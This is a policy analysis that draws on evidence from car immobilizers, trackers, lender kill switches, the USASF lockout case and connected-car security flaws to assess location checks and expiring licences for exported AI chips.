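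This evidence is weaker than the Dutch study because owners chose whether to get the upgrade, and careful owners may have been more likely to get it. The measured benefit has shrunk since an earlier analysis, reported in IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, in which upgraded cars had 53% fewer theft claims and 64% fewer whole-car thefts.

The gap narrowed because theft of cars without the upgrade also fell, especially in late 2024, so the narrowing doesn't mean that the upgrade was failing. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that thieves were losing interest in both makes, whether or not a particular car had the upgrade. In the Netherlands, by contrast, protecting new cars had made older ones more attractive to thieves. This is probably because Dutch thieves could tell old cars from new ones, whereas American thieves had only a sticker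 to distinguish between similar Hyundais.

By December 2024, theft claims for cars eligible for the upgrade had fallen about 70% from their peak, to 11 per 1,000 for Hyundai and 10 for Kia. Both rates were still more than five times the rate for all makes, which was less than two per 1,000 according to The Drive's *Hyundais and Kias Are Harder to Steal Now*. Almost two years after the upgrade came out, only 41% of eligible Hyundais had it.

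Americans reported 659,880 stolen vehicles in 2025, 23% fewer than in 2024, after a 17% drop in 2024, according to Insurance Journal (2026). PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that thefts of Hyundais and Kias fell for the third year in a row, largely because of software updates and other prevention measures. The two makes' share of all thefts fell from 21% in 2023 to 14% in 2025, according to *Vehicle Thefts in 2025* on AutoSpies, a site for car enthusiasts. If those shares are right, thefts of the two makes fell by about 57% in two years, while thefts of all other makes fell by about 30%. The software updates probably explain a good part of the Hyundai and Kia decline, but car theft was falling anyway.

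### Trackers that do not stop the car

The closest comparison for location verification is a tracker that only helps police to recover a car, and LoJack is the best-studied example. In American cities thieves could not tell which cars had LoJack, so owners without it benefited too. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, a summary of research by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt, reports that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. Other things will have changed in those cities too, so the whole fall can't be attributed to LoJack.

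In Mexico, Ford put LoJack in certain new models in some states, and the public knew which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) found that thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48% in the states with coverage. But an earlier version, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), concluded that other owners were worse off because thieves knew which cars to avoid.

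Nvidia's monitoring requirement resembles the Mexican scheme, since smugglers know which companies it covers. The trackers that American officials have reportedly hidden in some server shipments are more like LoJack in Boston, because any shipment might contain one. Hidden trackers could deter smuggling even of shipments that don't have them. A visible scheme with partial coverage may mostly shift smuggling to companies it doesn't cover.

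### Remote locks and loan repayment

The best evidence that a remote lock gets borrowers to pay comes from home solar systems in Uganda. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) reports a randomised trial with Fenix, which sells these systems on credit and can switch them off remotely. Fenix also offers cash loans for school fees to customers who have paid off their system, and secures these loans with the same lock. A borrower who misses a payment loses electricity until payments resume.

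The researchers randomly assigned about 3,300 customers who had said they were interested in a loan to one of four groups. The first was offered a loan with the lock, the second was offered a loan without it, and the third, a control group, received no offer. The fourth accepted a loan with the lock and only then learned that the lock would not apply. The loans were otherwise identical. Each was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings, with a deposit of 50,000 and 100 daily payments of 3,000 (a little under a dollar).

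A lock might improve repayment by changing how borrowers behave, or by putting off people who already expect to miss payments (selection). The surprise group made it possible to separate these effects because its members had agreed to the lock but did not face it. Any difference in repayment between them and the locked borrowers therefore comes from behaviour, while any difference between them and borrowers who were never asked to accept a lock comes from selection.

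After 200 days, 66% of borrowers with the lock had fully repaid, compared with 47% of those without it. After 150 days, the average borrower with the lock had repaid 70% of the loan, compared with 57% without it. Changes in borrowers' behaviour accounted for about nine points of that 13-point gap, and differences in who took the loans accounted for the rest, though this selection effect was not statistically significant on its own. There was selection in take-up, as 44% of customers accepted a loan with the lock and 51% accepted one without it. All borrowers received frequent payment reminders, so the lock did more than remind them to pay.

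The published version, *Digital Collateral* (2024), finds that the lock raised the lender's rate of return by 49 percentage points. But according to the working paper, loans in the trial still lost an average of 3.7% a month with the lock, compared with 6.9% without it. For the trial, Fenix had accepted riskier customers than usual and lent them more. Its earlier loans, made with the lock and its usual screening, had earned 5.1% a month, which suggests that the lock does not make up for weaker screening.

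Households offered a loan, with or without the lock, spent 26% more per child on schooling, and enrolment rose from 88% to 91% in a typical family with three school-age children. The researchers found no measurable harm to household finances. But the median household with a locked loan had no solar power on 50 of the first 200 days. Even in a trial that counts as a success, the lock caused hardship among people who had already paid off one loan.

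Gertler, Green and colleagues (*The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*, 2025) studied lockable smartphones sold on credit to about 30,000 people in Mexico. They estimated that access to this credit was worth as much to borrowers as a 3.4% rise in income. All the phones had the lock, and the experiment varied only the price and the deposit, so the estimate depends on an economic model of what borrowers would have done otherwise. They also used the model to estimate that the safest borrowers would be better off if they could miss about ten payments before the lock took effect, even after paying the higher prices this would require.

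There appears to be no study of comparable quality on starter interrupters in cars. The nearest is an Asian Development Bank survey of 2,487 tricycle taxi drivers in the Philippines, some of whom had loans from a company that could switch off their engines. Development Asia's *Fintech Unlocks Financing Opportunities for Filipino Tricycle Drivers* reports that drivers with the device earned more than the others but were more likely to have missed a payment in the previous six months. The survey can't show whether the device caused either difference, because drivers were not assigned to it at random. The bank planned a randomised trial as a follow-up.

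The figures for American cars come from companies that sell the devices. PassTime says its product cut late payments from 29% to 7% (Van Allen 2014, *Car Lenders Turn to Remote Disabling Devices for Missed Payments*). Sekurus, another maker, told Electronic Payments International that its device lowers defaults from about 30% to about 5%. These effects are larger than the one in Uganda, but neither report describes a comparison group, so some of the improvement might have other causes, such as a lender tightening its standards when it installed the devices. Interrupters probably do improve repayment, since the incentive is much the same as with the solar lock and most people need their car badly, but it is unclear by how much. Lenders' claim that the devices widen access to credit needs separate evidence.

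### Would chip controls work for the same reasons?

The Dutch mandate worked partly because it covered every new car, and van Ours and Vollaard warn that an optional device might do less. Full coverage should be easier to achieve with chips in one respect, because a government could reach almost every new one by regulating a few designers. Data centres also replace their chips much faster than a country replaces its cars, so the number of unprotected chips would fall sooner.

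In the meantime, smugglers could buy older chips without the control, or chips first sold inside the United States, which the June text of the Chip Security Act does not cover. Adding controls to chips already in use would be slow. Most eligible Hyundai cars still lacked the upgrade after almost two years, even though their owners had an obvious interest in protecting them. Petrie's licensing firmware gives chip owners no such protection, so voluntary uptake would probably be even lower.

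A control can also deter theft by making the stolen goods worth less. An immobilizer barely lowers a stolen car's value, because a thief who has the key can sell a car that works normally. That may be another reason immobilizers had a weak effect on thefts of executive cars. Ping-based location verification has the same limitation, because a smuggled chip computes just as well in Shenzhen as in Johor and its value to the final buyer hardly changes. The check mainly increases the risk to the people who sell the chip.

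An expiring permission would directly reduce the value of a smuggled chip, but the size of the reduction depends on how reliably the control stops such chips. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000 legally, and a buyer in China who expects to use it for four years would pay up to $60,000. If a control stopped a quarter of the remaining smuggled chips at the end of each year, the buyer could expect about 2.7 years of use and might pay up to $41,000. The smuggler's margin would fall from $30,000 to $11,000, which would drive some smugglers out of business, but not all. If smuggled chips reliably halted when an eight-day licence expired, however, hardly anyone would pay for one. Against a rich buyer, a control that works most of the time may therefore achieve much less than one that almost always works.

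The hardest condition for chip controls to meet is limiting the attacker's time. A thief on a street has to start a car within minutes, before someone notices, but a company with smuggled chips can keep them in its own building for years and pay engineers to study them. It may also spread the cost of defeating the control over thousands of identical chips. Dutch thieves needed about ten years to find an electronic way around the immobilizer, and they had far fewer resources than a large technology company or a state. Delay still has some value because a chip is most useful while it is new, and a control that held for three years would protect the most advanced chips for much of that period.

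Location checks are less exposed to this problem, because a chip that stops responding gives investigators a lead no matter how long the new holder spends taking it apart. This puts the pressure on resellers and small cloud companies. Like Fenix's borrowers, they have something to lose because they need the supplier to keep dealing with them, unlike a trader who sets up a company for a single shipment.

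Even if a chip control reduced smuggling, that would be hard to prove. Owners report stolen cars to the police, but the buyer and seller of a smuggled chip both want to keep the sale secret. Fewer known cases could mean that there is less smuggling or that smugglers are hiding it better. The Commerce Department could learn more by introducing the control for different products at different dates, much as European carmakers did with immobilizers, and sending inspectors to count a random sample of chips with and without the control.

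## What happened when lenders could switch off borrowers' cars?

Lenders who could disable borrowers' cars probably collected more of what they were owed, but some also stranded people who had paid on time. In the best-documented case, an American loan company wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times over about seven years. This happened because the system for disabling cars relied on the company's bad records, not because of hacking or, apparently, malice.

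### How the devices spread

Weil's *Auto Controllers* traces starter interrupters to On Time, a product of the late 1990s. On Time was a wallet-sized computer, wired between the ignition and the starter motor, that used payment codes. Mel Farr, a former American football player who owned a chain of dealerships, used it in thousands of his car loans. In August 1999 the device's inventor estimated that 15,000 to 20,000 were on the road.

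The models that followed in the mid-2000s added satellite positioning and a wireless modem, which let lenders disable a car on command from a website or, later, a phone. PassTime had sold 1.5 million of these devices by 2013.

The head of collections at a Louisiana credit union told the *New York Times* that he had disabled a car while he was shopping at Walmart. The newspaper's investigation, which also ran in the *Bend Bulletin* as *Miss a payment?* (2014), reported that the roughly two million devices then in use covered about a quarter of American subprime car loans (loans to people with credit scores of 640 or below).

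Later estimates are higher but measure something broader. According to The Truth About Cars' *FTC Hunting for Abuse in Auto Lenders' Implementation of Kill Switches*, PassTime said in 2017 that between 35% and 70% of cars bought with subprime loans had some version of the hardware. PassTime had a commercial reason to make its product sound normal. Weil cites a figure of about 70% for 2016, which includes trackers that cannot disable a car. So the share of borrowers whose lenders could disable their cars may not have changed much after 2014.

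### From a missed payment to a lockout

Lenders follow different steps before disabling a car over a late payment. USASF Servicing, the company responsible for the 7,500 wrongful lockouts, first used warning tones. Starting the day after a missed payment, the car beeped for ten seconds whenever the driver turned it on or off. This continued for four days, and USASF disabled the car once the borrower was five days late. Under the company's own rules, a promise to pay should have prevented both the tones and the lockout.

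The Louisiana manager was more patient. He first tried to reach the borrower by phone or in person, typically waited at least 30 days, and disabled the car only when it was at the borrower's home or workplace. None of the borrowers or consumer lawyers the *Times* interviewed objected to how his credit union used the devices. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Commerce and Labor* (2015) record a Reno finance company describing a similar routine to state legislators.

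A locked-out borrower can pay, persuade the lender to re-enable the car, or use an emergency code. CAG Acceptance, an Arizona lender, said it gave customers two such codes per pay period. But Atta-Krah cites reports from borrowers whose codes did not work, or who received only one a month.

### Two borrowers in Las Vegas

In March 2014 Mary Bolender, a single mother in Las Vegas, needed to take her ten-year-old daughter to an emergency room. The girl had asthma and a temperature of 103.5°F (39.7°C). Bolender's van would not start because her lender, CAG, had disabled it over a payment that was three days late. She had to pay more than $389 to get it going again, and she did not have the money that morning.

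Bolender is the source for the medical emergency. The evidence for the payment dates is stronger, because the Bend Bulletin reports that payment records show she was not in default any of the four times her van was locked that year. CAG declined to comment on her case. The original report describes a van that would not start, though some retellings, including Atta-Krah's, say the lender shut it off while she was driving to the hospital.

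The other well-known case is less certain. T. Candice Smith, another CAG borrower, was driving to work in the far-left lane of Interstate 15 when, by her account, the steering wheel locked and the engine stopped. She barely reached the shoulder, heard the device chirping and phoned for a code to restart the car. Smith (2013) told Nevada legislators in *Prepared Testimony of T. Candice Smith* that the man who answered said the device was not supposed to stop a moving car. She said it happened again later on a city street.

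CAG's general manager said the device could not shut off a moving car. PassTime, which made the device, said its products prevent a car from starting but do not shut off a running engine. Tom Hudson, the car finance lawyer, wrote in Auto Dealer Today that there was no verified instance of a lender using an interrupter to stop a moving vehicle.

However, a Las Vegas lawyer made the same claim as Smith, saying that the devices had shut off three of his clients' cars while they were moving, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Commerce and Labor* (2013). At the same hearing, PassTime's representative first said the devices' failure rate was less than 0.5%, then less than 0.05%, and said she did not have the exact figure.

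Weil suggests an explanation that would fit both accounts. Old cars stall, and a driver who stalls in traffic can't restart if the lender has already blocked the starter. Bad installation could also be the cause. Smith and CAG reached a confidential settlement, and the cause remains unproven.

The rest of Smith's testimony has received less attention, though everyone agrees the device can do what she described. One evening, she said, she waited four hours in a car park for the lender to re-enable her car, although she had made every payment in full and on time. In April 2012 the car locked at the dealership during an oil change and blocked the service area, so a mechanic took the device out. The finance company then went to court to get the car back. The judge let Smith keep it for the time being, provided she had the device reinstalled. The following Monday the car stopped in the street,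 and the employee who handled her case was on vacation. The car was working again by late that night.

Smith and her lawyer said the judge eventually ruled that the device agreement broke Nevada's rule requiring a car loan contract to be a single document. PassTime's lobbyist said at the same hearing that a judge had ruled the other way.

### The case against USASF

USASF handled the loans for U.S. Auto Sales, a "buy here, pay here" dealer with 31 dealerships in the American Southeast. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sued USASF on August 2, 2023. Its complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), covers conduct since 2016.

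Of the 7,500 or more wrongful lockouts, at least 5,200 affected borrowers who were not in default or had promised to pay. In at least 1,500 other cases, USASF disabled the car after explicitly promising the borrower that it would not. The company also sent more than 71,000 mistaken warnings. The warning tones went on for four days for many borrowers, and for longer in hundreds of cases. USASF admitted these mistakes to the bureau and blamed them on programming errors, system failures and human error.

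The complaint doesn't give the total number of lockouts, so we can't work out what share were wrongful, but we can roughly compare the wrongful lockouts with the number of customers. About 64,000 people bought one of the dealer's add-on insurance products between February 2017 and August 2021. The dealer must have had more customers than that, so there were probably fewer than 12 wrongful lockouts for every 100 customers, which is still a lot for a mistake that can make someone miss a day's work.

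The bureau relied on the general ban on unfair practices in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, rather than arguing that interrupters themselves were illegal. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. Here the injury was losing the use of a car. Borrowers who had already paid could do nothing more to avoid it, and disabling the cars of people who were not in default benefited nobody. The test doesn't require bad intent, so it can cover lockouts caused by faulty software.

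The complaint also accused USASF of billing customers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, withholding refunds, misapplying payments and wrongly repossessing cars. The double-billing error made some customers delinquent, and USASF repossessed their cars as a result.

USASF filed for bankruptcy 23 days after the bureau sued and never answered the complaint. Under American procedure, a defendant who defaults concedes the facts in the complaint, so no court heard evidence about what went wrong. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found the company liable in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC*. The judge wrote that any "minute benefit" from cheaper loans was far smaller than the harm from unpredictable and unlawful fees and collections.

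The judge was less satisfied with the bureau's damages figures and wanted evidence for them. The bureau's lawyers had told their data scientist to assume $500 of harm for each wrongful lockout and $100 for each day of wrongful tones. The bureau then offered an expert on car finance, who defended the same figures as conservative. In November 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia accepted them. It put the damage from lockouts at about $3.8 million and from tones at about $21.3 million, which at $100 a day is more than 212,000 days of wrongful tones.

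Including the other claims, the judgment came to $32.6 million for consumers and a $10 million penalty, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. It's unclear how much of this borrowers will receive, because their claim is unsecured and they have to share what is left of a bankrupt company with its other creditors. The court also banned USASF from breaking the law again, but noted that the ban would have little practical effect because the company had closed. CFPB says the dealer had wound down most of its businesses in April 2023, months before the lawsuit.

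The bureau has since retreated from enforcement. *CFPB Dropped Enforcement Actions July 2026 Update* (2026), a count by the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, lists 47 cases that the bureau dismissed or terminated under its acting director, Russell Vought. By July 2026, the bureau had started only one new case under Vought, against a failed financial technology company, so it had brought none over interrupters.

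The bureau has also released companies from earlier orders. In July 2025 it ended a 2024 order against Fay Servicing, a mortgage company, and waived any alleged breaches, according to the CFPB. National Mortgage News' *CFPB terminates 2024 consent order against Fay Servicing* reports that the bureau left the penalty and the compensation in place. A lender with records like USASF's now faces less risk of federal enforcement, though some states have their own rules on these devices.

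### The case for the lockout

Critics of interrupters ask what a mother with a sick child should do if her car won't start at two in the morning. Hudson, who defends the devices, replies by asking what she would do if the lender had towed it. With an interrupter, she can get the car working again by making a phone call. After a repossession, she would probably have to wait until the next day, pay for towing and storage, and live with a damaged credit record. Repossessions also sometimes turn violent, and a remote lockout avoids the confrontation.

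This is a good argument when the borrower really is in default. The lender has a right to take the car, and most people would rather have their car disabled than repossessed. PassTime told Pew Charitable Trusts that a lockout can also leave time to negotiate a payment plan.

Lenders also argue that some borrowers would get no loan without interrupters. CAG's average customer had a credit score of 500 and two earlier repossessions or written-off debts. Its finance director told the 2013 hearing that the company lent $4.8 million in 2009, before it adopted interrupters, and just over $22 million in 2011. Late payment fell from 28% in 2009 to under 9% in 2012.

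The interrupters probably account for some of this growth, but 2009 was also the low point of a severe recession, and subprime car lending was recovering across the country. The Ugandan trial is better evidence that locks help lenders, but it also suggested that a lock does not make up for weaker screening. Atta-Krah similarly argues that American lenders treat the device as a substitute for checking whether the borrower can afford the car.

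Smith told the legislators that CAG required an interrupter even though her credit score was 690, well above the usual subprime cut-off, and she had already paid off another car. Witnesses have also disagreed about whether borrowers get a cheaper loan in return for accepting the device. An industry representative told the 2015 hearing that they typically do, but gave no figures. A legal aid lawyer whom Weil quotes testified that installing the device does not lower the rate.

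Borrowers rarely object to the device at the time of sale. In an industry survey cited by CBS News' *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine*, 1% of respondents said their customers had objected. That is weak evidence of consent, because a person with bad credit who needs a car to get to work may have no other offer.

Hudson's argument fails for wrongful lockouts. He compares a lockout with a repossession, but a lender can't lawfully repossess a car from someone who isn't in default. Without the interrupter, Bolender's van would have started, and so would the cars of borrowers whom USASF locked out after they had paid.

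The phone call also works less well than he suggests, because it helps only if someone answers, has the authority to restore the car and believes the borrower. Smith waited all day despite having a lawyer.

USASF wrongly repossessed at least 82 cars and carried out at least 7,500 wrongful lockouts. The court accepted that a typical wrongful repossession did ten times as much harm as a wrongful lockout. But there were so many more lockouts that they did over seven times as much damage in total, $3.8 million against about $0.5 million.

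The likely reason is that lockouts take little effort. A repossession requires a tow truck and a driver, which gives the lender a reason to check the account first. Disabling a car takes a click, or no human action at all if software does it. USASF generally waited 60 days before sending someone to take a car, but only five before disabling it. Lockouts, though milder, therefore affected many more people than repossessions did, including many more by mistake.

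### Bad records, broken limits and pressure

Most of USASF's wrongful lockouts came from inaccurate records or from systems that failed to pass on accurate ones. The company meant to disable only the cars of borrowers who were five days late and had made no promise to pay. It would have wrongly locked out far fewer people if its software had correctly identified those borrowers. Better bookkeeping and a quick way for borrowers to prove that they had paid would fix this kind of failure.

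CAG knew exactly how late Bolender was when it disabled her van, so accurate records would not have helped her. She was three days behind, and Nevada's standard car loan contract defined default as 30 days. Lawyers for borrowers call this "electronic repossession", because the lender gets the effect of taking the car before it has the right to take it. Wisconsin's financial regulator took the same view in 2012. The remedy here is a clear limit on when the lender may disable a car, and someone with the power to enforce it.

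A lender that keeps accurate records and stays within the contract can still use the switch to put unreasonable pressure on a borrower. Erin Hayes, a North Carolina borrower interviewed by Pew, forgot a payment in 2013 and found after work, 20 minutes from home, that her car would not start. The lender turned it back on for one hour and told her that it would disable the car again if she had not paid by then.

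The device is meant to put pressure on borrowers, so it is hard to say when that pressure becomes abuse. But threatening to disable a car only works if the borrower has the money or can find it. A legal aid lawyer in Las Vegas told Pew that many of her clients' payments fell due at the end of their pay period, when they had little left, and that "their cars were off most of the time". Moving the due date might have helped those borrowers and their lenders more than disabling the cars did.

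Lenders can pressure borrowers by threatening to disable their cars, even if they never do it. The Truth About Cars reported that when the Federal Trade Commission asked two car lenders about these devices in 2017, one concern was that debt collectors might threaten to disable or repossess cars before they had legal grounds to. One of the two lenders said it used trackers but not kill switches.

### What the same mistakes would do to chips

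AI chips could suffer from all three problems. A register of chip locations would go out of date whenever a company moved its servers or a reseller forgot to report a sale. A data centre in Malaysia could then face the same problem that USASF caused for drivers in Georgia.

A controller could also use the system for something other than its intended purpose. A manufacturer with the power to halt diverted chips might use it to collect an unpaid bill, or a government might withhold licences from a lawful buyer during a trade dispute. The government might not even have to withhold them, because a cloud company whose chips will stop next week without a new licence has a strong reason to agree to demands unrelated to smuggling.

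Mistakes are the easiest of these problems to quantify. Suppose, for illustration, that exporters have sold 100,000 chips abroad and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them. Suppose also that a location check flags 95% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Lawful chips | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
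| All chips | 1,940 | 98,060 | 100,000 |

The check produces 950 true alerts and 990 false ones, so just over half of all alerts are wrong, even though the check is right at least 95% of the time with either kind of chip. There are 99 lawful chips for every diverted one, so even a small error rate among lawful chips produces many false alerts.

The result depends heavily on how common diversion is. If smugglers had diverted only 100 of the 100,000 chips, the same check would produce 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about 91% of the alerts would be wrong. The better an automatic system deters smuggling, the larger the share of its alerts that wrongly flag honest customers.

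False alerts would also accumulate over repeated checks. If regulators ran this check every month and the errors were independent, about 11% of lawful chips would receive at least one false alert within a year. In practice the errors would probably cluster. One data centre with a bad connection might cause hundreds of false alerts at once, which a single phone call could clear.

If each alert triggered a shutdown, the first round would stop 990 lawful chips along with the 950 diverted ones. If the lawful chips were in 99 data centres with 1,000 chips each, and the false alerts were spread evenly, each data centre would lose about ten chips. That could disrupt more than those ten chips, because a training run that links many chips may have to pause when a few fail.

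A more accurate check that wrongly flagged 0.1% of lawful chips would produce only 99 false alerts, and about nine in ten alerts would be correct. A regulator using ping-based verification could achieve some of this improvement by pinging flagged chips again.

An inquiry can weed out most of the false alerts. If investigators followed up all 1,940 alerts in the original example, and confirmed 95% of the diverted chips but also 5% of the lawful ones, they would be left with about 903 diverted chips and 50 lawful ones. About 95% of the confirmed cases would then be right. This works only if the inquiry uses different evidence from the original check, such as an inspection to see whether the chip is in its rack. An investigator who looks up the chip in the same outdated register will repeat the mistake, much as a USASF employee who looked at the borrower's account would have seen the same missing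 payment.

Waiting for an inquiry does little harm by comparison. If a smuggled chip is useful for four years, a two-week inquiry gives its new holder about 1% more use. Two weeks may be too long in some emergencies, but a chip that left Malaysia a month ago isn't an emergency. An alert should therefore start an inquiry, and any shutdown should wait for the result.

The same caution applies to milder penalties. A supplier that cuts off a customer after one unexplained alert could seriously harm an honest business, even if the customer's chips keep running.

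Under offline licensing, a regulator would have to keep issuing licences during an inquiry to avoid cutting customers off. Petrie's example licence lasts just under eight days, so a two-week inquiry would otherwise cause a shutdown. It would be safest to renew licences automatically until an official decides otherwise. At USASF, by contrast, repossessions went ahead by default. Until December 2021, it had no process for automatically telling its repossession contractor to hold off when a customer paid, and at least 47 customers lost their cars after making a payment that should have prevented it.

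## How secure have remote disablement systems proved?

Researchers have repeatedly found that outsiders could take over remote controls covering millions of vehicles, but there are few known cases of attackers disabling cars this way. Server failures have stranded far more drivers. The worst documented failure left thousands of Americans unable to start their cars in March 2026.

### One login, many cars

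In February 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or their horns kept sounding. They had all bought their cars from Texas Auto Center, a dealership that used a web-based interrupter system on customers who fell behind with payments. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that the problems were first attributed to a system failure and ended only when the dealership reset its passwords.

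Police arrested a 20-year-old former employee in March and charged him with breach of computer security. They said he had used a former colleague's password, according to Carlton (2010) in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*. Some owners lost wages and had to pay for tow trucks. The dealership had closed the man's account when it laid him off, according to a Wired report quoted by Schneier in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control*, but his colleague's account gave him access to the cars of all 1,100 customers who had the device. Closing his account did little good because any other account could be used to do the same damage. A limit of, say, ten cars a day per account would have helped more, and a dealership of that size would rarely need to exceed it.

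Much larger companies have had similar weaknesses. In January 2023 a group led by the security researcher Sam Curry disclosed flaws at Spireon, an American fleet-tracking company whose customers included police forces and ambulance services. The group had gained administrator access, which it estimated was enough to send commands to 15.5 million vehicles, including to unlock the doors or disable the starter. Spireon said it had met the researcher and immediately taken remedial measures.

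In June 2024, Curry and other researchers also found a flaw in Kia's dealer website. An outsider could have tracked, unlocked or started Kias made after 2013 in under 30 seconds, even if the owner did not subscribe to the connected service, according to The Express Tribune's *Kia Dealer Portal Flaw Puts Millions of Cars at Risk* (2024). Kia repaired the site that August, before the researchers published. In January 2025, Curry and Shubham Shah described a similar flaw in Subaru's Starlink service, which covered cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru had fixed it within 24 hours, according to Malwarebytes' *Millions of cars could be tracked and unlocked by a hidden* (2026).

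Even after these disclosures, two researchers found in early 2026 that they could open and start any internet-connected car from two carmakers, in several regions of the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. The companies have since patched their systems. This case and the Kia case exposed commands to open and start cars, not to disable them, so they are evidence of how well carmakers guard their command systems in general.

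Connected cars are often vulnerable through software outside the car. *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026) reports that more than a third of the software flaws in a Swedish study of connected cars were in external apps, websites and cloud services. The study covered 413 flaws found between January 2022 and September 2024, and the external share was almost three times as high as in earlier research, according to InternetUA's *Найрозумніші функції вашого автомобіля відкривають двері для хакерів* (2026). The increase may only mean that researchers now examine websites more closely, and a flaw does not necessarily lead to an attack.

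The rarity of real attacks is less reassuring for chips than for cars. Few criminals would gain from disabling a stranger's car, but a hostile state might gain a great deal from halting another country's data centres. The state could also keep a flaw secret and exploit it in a crisis instead of reporting it.

The damage an attacker could do with a stolen login depends on the design. Under command shutdown, the attacker can stop every device accessible from that login within moments. Under expiring permission, an attacker who took over a licensing office could withhold new licences but could not cancel those already on the chips, so the regulator would have days or weeks to regain control.

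The attacker could also issue licences to smuggled chips. This is probably the greater insider risk, because an employee who issued them could expect a large bribe. In the earlier illustration, a smuggler could make up to $30,000 on each chip, so licences for 10,000 chips could protect up to $300 million in profit. Lawful customers would also notice nothing wrong, whereas they would complain about a wrongful shutdown.

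### Flaws that stay in the car

Kia and Subaru could protect all their customers by fixing their own websites. A flaw in the device itself is harder to fix, especially if the manufacturer does not respond to reports of it.

The cybersecurity firm BitSight found serious flaws in a GPS vehicle tracker made by the Chinese company MiCODUS. An attacker could have taken control of any tracker of that model and cut off the vehicle's fuel, according to *MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)* (2022) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA rated the worst flaws 9.8 out of 10 for severity. More than 1.5 million vehicles had the company's trackers, Paganini (2022) reported in *Million of vehicles can be attacked via MiCODUS MV720 GPS Trackers*.

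BitSight began trying to reach MiCODUS in September 2021, and CISA joined the effort the following April. According to Claims Journal's *Researchers* (2022), these attempts failed and both organizations published warnings in July 2022, with BitSight telling users to disable the tracker immediately. CISA later added that MiCODUS had "reportedly fixed" the flaws. CISA knew of no public exploit targeting them.

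CISA issued a similar warning in 2025 about SinoTrack, another Chinese manufacturer. An outsider could have tracked vehicles and, "where supported", cut power to the fuel pump, according to CISA's *SinoTrack GPS Receiver*, which lists every version of the company's platform as affected. By its own count, SinoTrack had more than six million trackers in use. Security researcher Raúl Ignacio Cruz Jiménez had reported the flaws, which were still unpatched a week after the warning, according to Help Net Security's *SinoTrack GPS vulnerabilities may allow attackers to track, control vehicles*.

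In July 2026, computer scientists at the University of California San Diego announced that KARR, an alarm system that dealers had installed mainly in Southern California, exposed at least 2.2 million cars to thieves. *Vulnerabilities in Car Anti-Theft Device* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account that someone within Bluetooth range could unlock the car, switch off the alarm, or disable the ignition and strand the driver. The attack works only on nearby cars, unlike one that uses a company-wide login. Even a prompt patch for such a flaw may not reach the car.

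Acrisure, which sells the system, released a fix on July 20, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. But each owner has to install the fix through the KARR app, according to Claims Journal's *Computer Scientists* (2026). The researchers estimate that at least half of the owners never asked for the device. Malwarebytes notes that roughly a million people are therefore unlikely to have the app, including many who bought their cars second-hand.

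The flaw was avoidable. UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems* tested six add-on systems of this kind and found that three had robust security. It also recommends that a new phone be able to connect only after someone presses a button inside the car, which a thief outside could not do.

Patches should reach AI chips faster than cars, since data centres employ people to maintain their machines and a few companies own a large share of the chips. Expiring permission would also let the regulator press owners to patch, by refusing a new licence to any chip without the latest update. Under command shutdown, an unpatched chip would keep running and stay open to hijackers. But refusing licences could stop a hospital's chips because its staff were late with an update.

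A design flaw in Petrie's security blocks could not be repaired, because the blocks are circuits in the chip. The firmware version of offline licensing is easier to attack but also easier to fix.

### When the controller's servers fail

On November 19, 2021, Tesla owners in several countries could not unlock or start their cars by phone because the company's servers had failed. Tesla restored the service within hours, according to WNYC's *A hiccup at Tesla left some owners stranded* (2021). TechRadar's *Tesla drivers left out in the cold after server outage* points out that owners who carried a physical key could still open their cars. The key did not depend on the servers, so the failure mainly inconvenienced owners who were not carrying one.

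Customers of Intoxalock, an Iowa company, had no such key. Intoxalock makes ignition interlocks, breath testers that American courts and licensing authorities require in the cars of many people caught driving drunk. The driver has to blow into the device before the car will start. The device also acts as a permission that expires, because the car will not start if the driver misses a regular calibration at a service centre, due every 25 to 30 days for some drivers in Connecticut.

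On March 14, 2026, the car breathalyzer firm Intoxalock suffered a cyberattack and paused some of its systems as a precaution, according to CT Mirror (2026). Service centres could no longer calibrate the breathalyzers, so sober drivers whose calibration was due could not start their cars. One driver quoted in Slashdot's *Cyberattack on a Car Breathalyzer Firm Leaves Drivers Stuck* called the vehicles "giant paperweights". An auto shop in Maine had a car park full of stranded vehicles for at least a week, according to Security Boulevard's *Intoxalock Vehicle Breathalyzers Downed by Cyberattack, Leave Drivers Stranded* (2026).

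The company took four days to offer a fallback. On March 17 its status page still read, "Your device is operating". The next day the company let service centres grant a ten-day extension, except in Michigan and Washington (Intoxalock, 2026). Drivers whose cars were already disabled first had to get them to a service centre, and the company promised to reimburse towing. After it restored its systems on March 22, drivers in Tennessee had until March 24 to return for calibration or risk having to repeat their whole interlock programme.

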